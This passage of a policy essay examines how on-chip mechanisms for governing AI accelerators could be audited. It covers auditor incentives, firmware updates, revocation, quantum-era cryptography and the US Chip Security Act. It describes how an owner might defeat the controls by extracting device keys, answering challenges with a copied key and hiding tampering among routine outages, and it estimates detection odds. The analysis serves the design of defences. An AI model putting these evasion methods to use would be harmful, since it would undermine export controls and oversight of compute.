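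An international body would suit a treaty, but states would first have to negotiate its powers, and it would have to recruit chip specialists, whom the industry pays well. It could begin by running the random draw and the public register, which take much less expertise than inspecting the chips.

### Paying inspectors and letting them report failures

Auditors who depend on the company they inspect for future work have a reason to be lenient. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent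 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The same arrangement would work for chips. A levy of $130 on each accelerator would cover the $13 million. Inspectors would get the same fee whatever they found, and a second laboratory would reanalyse one set of pictures in ten. If an inspector saves $20,000 by skipping the work on a chip, and a recheck always reveals the omission, a penalty above $200,000 makes skipping unprofitable.

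Repeat checks are less useful against an inspector who does the work but plays down the results, perhaps because they hope for a job with the maker. Rotating inspectors and barring them from such jobs for a few years would help, but few people have the necessary skills, and a strict ban would leave even fewer available.

Auditors will have to sign secrecy agreements to see the layout. The agreement should list what they may publish whatever they find: the versions they examined, the tests they ran, the result for each claim and any files the company refused to show. Auditors can withhold details that would help an attacker until customers have had time to respond, but there should be a deadline, because the company would otherwise have little reason to hurry. The company should also announce each audit before it begins, so that everyone can see if a report is missing.

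Liability is a harder problem. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they arrived. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

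A chip auditor liable for every missed flaw might face a claim for the whole $3 billion batch, and few laboratories could insure against that. It seems more workable for the maker to pay to replace bad chips, and for the auditor to pay only if it skipped a promised test or misreported a result. If the auditor is a state agency or international body, it may be immune from lawsuits, so its members would need another way to punish careless work.

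### Firmware updates and new revisions

An audit result applies to one chip revision running particular firmware. The auditors could issue it as a signed statement that lists the revision, the production batch and the firmware hashes, and expires after a year. A verifier would accept a chip's report only if it matched a current statement.

Each firmware update then needs a review before verifiers accept it. Reviewers can concentrate on the changed lines and rerun the old proofs, which takes much less time than a new audit. An urgent security fix may not be able to wait, so the auditors could approve it for 30 days while they finish the review. Many chips reject firmware with a lower version number than the one they have, so if the fix turns out to be harmful, the maker has to reissue the old code under a higher number.

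Petrie and Aarne suggest that the governance mechanism should accept an update only if enough parties on a fixed list have approved it, with different parties for different kinds of update. Updates that change the list itself should need the widest agreement, because otherwise a group that can pass one update could give itself control of all later ones.

A new chip revision invalidates part of the audit. Equivalence checking can confine the design review to what changed, but the new masks could contain a new Trojan, so someone has to photograph chips from the new run. A handful should be enough to catch a Trojan in the masks. The same applies if production moves to another factory.

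### New attacks on old chips

A newly discovered attack can defeat a chip that has not changed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, says that one of the main limits of on-chip verification is that hardware flaws cannot be patched after manufacture. If the annual chance of a serious new attack were 10 per cent, a chip would have a 59 per cent chance of going five years without one (0.9⁵).

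The auditors should keep some chips from every batch, with test keys in them, and try each new published attack on those. If one works, they have to decide how much trust to withdraw. If new firmware can block the attack, verifiers can stop accepting older versions. If it can't, revoking the whole batch would immediately make $3 billion worth of hardware unacceptable, even though the attack might require weeks of laboratory work on each chip. The auditors could instead mark the batch as acceptable only in data centres that admit inspectors.

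The owner will also want to know who can revoke a chip. If an accelerator stops working without a valid certificate, anyone who controls revocation can shut it down. Revocation that stops chips should require agreement from several parties and a published reason, and the owner should be able to appeal before it takes effect. Revoking only a chip's right to make trusted reports does less damage if abused, so it can take effect faster.

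### Key extraction and signed challenges

A well-equipped owner might extract the device key from a chip in use. The owner could then forge reports about location or computation, but not licences, because the chip checks those with somebody else's public key.

Repeated challenges make the theft of a chip's key harder to hide. The auditors send each chip a fresh random number at unpredictable times, and the chip signs it together with a counter that goes up by one each time. If a copied key is in use elsewhere, the original and the copy will eventually send conflicting counts. But the owner can avoid this by using only the copy to answer challenges.

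Before that, the owner usually has to take the chip out of service to extract the key. If challenges arrive at random, every six hours on average, a chip that is offline for 24 hours will miss at least one with a probability of

1 − e^(−24/6) ≈ 98%.

Chips also go offline when nobody has tampered with them. At the rate of interruptions Meta had when it trained Llama 3, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. An owner who extracted keys from 1,000 chips over a year would add fewer than three a day, which nobody would notice in the totals.

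Inspectors can get around this by examining some of the chips that return to service. Suppose each chip is in a perfectly reliable tamper-evident enclosure, and inspectors check a random 5 per cent of returning chips, or about three a day. By the time the owner has opened 60 chips, there is a 95 per cent chance that the inspectors have caught at least one. They would still miss an attack from outside the enclosure that leaves no mark. They would also miss a chip that never returns while the owner uses a copy of its key to impersonate it, unless they also visit randomly chosen chips that appear to be running normally.

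### When the cryptography weakens

The mathematics behind the signatures can also fail. Many designers have begun to use lattice-based methods because a large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that most chips use today. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography written by an internal AI model, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

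Quasi-polynomial time grows far more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, an exponential method might need 2ⁿ = 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while a quasi-polynomial method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need 2¹⁰⁰. That is still enormous, but the gap between the two methods widens as n increases, so larger keys add much less protection than designers had expected.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice-based US standards for exchanging keys and signing. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it advised continuing the move to quantum-resistant methods. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026)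 that US officials urged a faster switch that same week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. A chip designer therefore has some reason to worry about both the old methods and the new ones.

It would be unwise to build only one signature method into a chip that will be in use for years. If that method is broken, an attacker could compute private keys from a public log of certificates, or sign firmware that removes the rule. An update that replaces the method won't help if the chip checks updates with the broken method, because an attacker could then install their own replacement.

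The safest arrangement is to require two signatures that rest on different mathematics, such as a lattice-based one and one that depends only on a hash function. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing during the chip's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. If only one failed, the chip could use the other to authenticate a replacement. The chip also needs a fuse that permanently retires the old method, because an attacker could otherwise make the chip accept it again. These features add code to permanent memory, and the auditors have to read that code before tape-out.

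### What the Chip Security Act asks for

American law may soon require a much narrower check, on where exported AI chips are. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Under the main clauses, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from the act becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department would also have to issue a rule requiring reports when a check fails or there is evidence of tampering.

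The mechanism does not have to be built into the hardware. The July 2025 draft of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* lists periodic on-site audits, periodic certification by an American company that it still controls the chips, location checks based on signal delays, and other methods the department finds reliable. The draft does not direct the department to require a hardware-based location check or a kill switch.

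The act's on-site audits would establish whether the chips are at the approved address. The July 2025 draft does not require anyone independent to examine the mechanism's design, compare the silicon with that design or check who holds the keys. The clauses that Rehman quotes from the later version do not add such a requirement. The closest provision is a Commerce Department study of possible improvements, which under the 2025 text would estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale.

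Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections let an owner move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, and wants random inspections instead. The act would also allow, but not require, the department to record every exported chip's location and user. Any later audit would need such a record to draw its sample.

The act now has a good chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bill's chip measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which includes chip-tracking requirements, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag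 innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) identifies the tracking measure as the Chip Security Act. The act was not yet law on 9 December, and negotiators may have changed its clauses since March.

### Can location checks work?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

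Foster's account is second-hand but plausible, since Nvidia has already built a location check for its customers. However, a company that can add such a check may not be able to make it reliable against an owner who wants to cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns that the check could itself be a weakness and endanger the systems that the chips power. That is a good argument for having outsiders examine the mechanism before millions of chips depend on it.

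*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a position between the two sides. It compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and favours delay-based location checks backed by physical inspections. These would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But CSET also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, decides whether to mandate one.

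To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by the bureau to run the servers that measure the delays and collect the reports. This would stop a chipmaker from judging its own customers' compliance, but it would not reveal a copied device key. The physical inspections might reveal one if inspectors had the chip in front of them sign a random number and found that another device was answering with the same key from somewhere else.

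### How soon could an audited block matter?

If the act became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, basic mechanisms would become compulsory by December 2027. The study of improvements would be due a year later, and the department could then take up to two more years to require them. Stronger mechanisms might therefore not be compulsory until the end of 2030, and the department could decide not to require any.

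Changing the hardware takes longer still. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a mechanism to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Using an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started work in January 2027, chips with the mechanism would displace the others between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. The second stage would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would make up a larger share of the total for longer.

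Neither stage includes time for an outside audit. Auditors who joined at the specification stage could do much of their work while the designers did theirs. If they first saw the block after tape-out, a serious finding could add months or push the mechanism into the next generation of chips.

Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. A firmware version could arrive much sooner than new hardware, but Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a closed chip than a separate processor with a published design.

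They also suggest adding such a processor to existing accelerators, for example by replacing the component that connects an accelerator to the network. This would save years and depend less on the accelerator's maker. But an owner may find an added part easier to disconnect, and the auditors would have to check two supply chains and the place where they meet.
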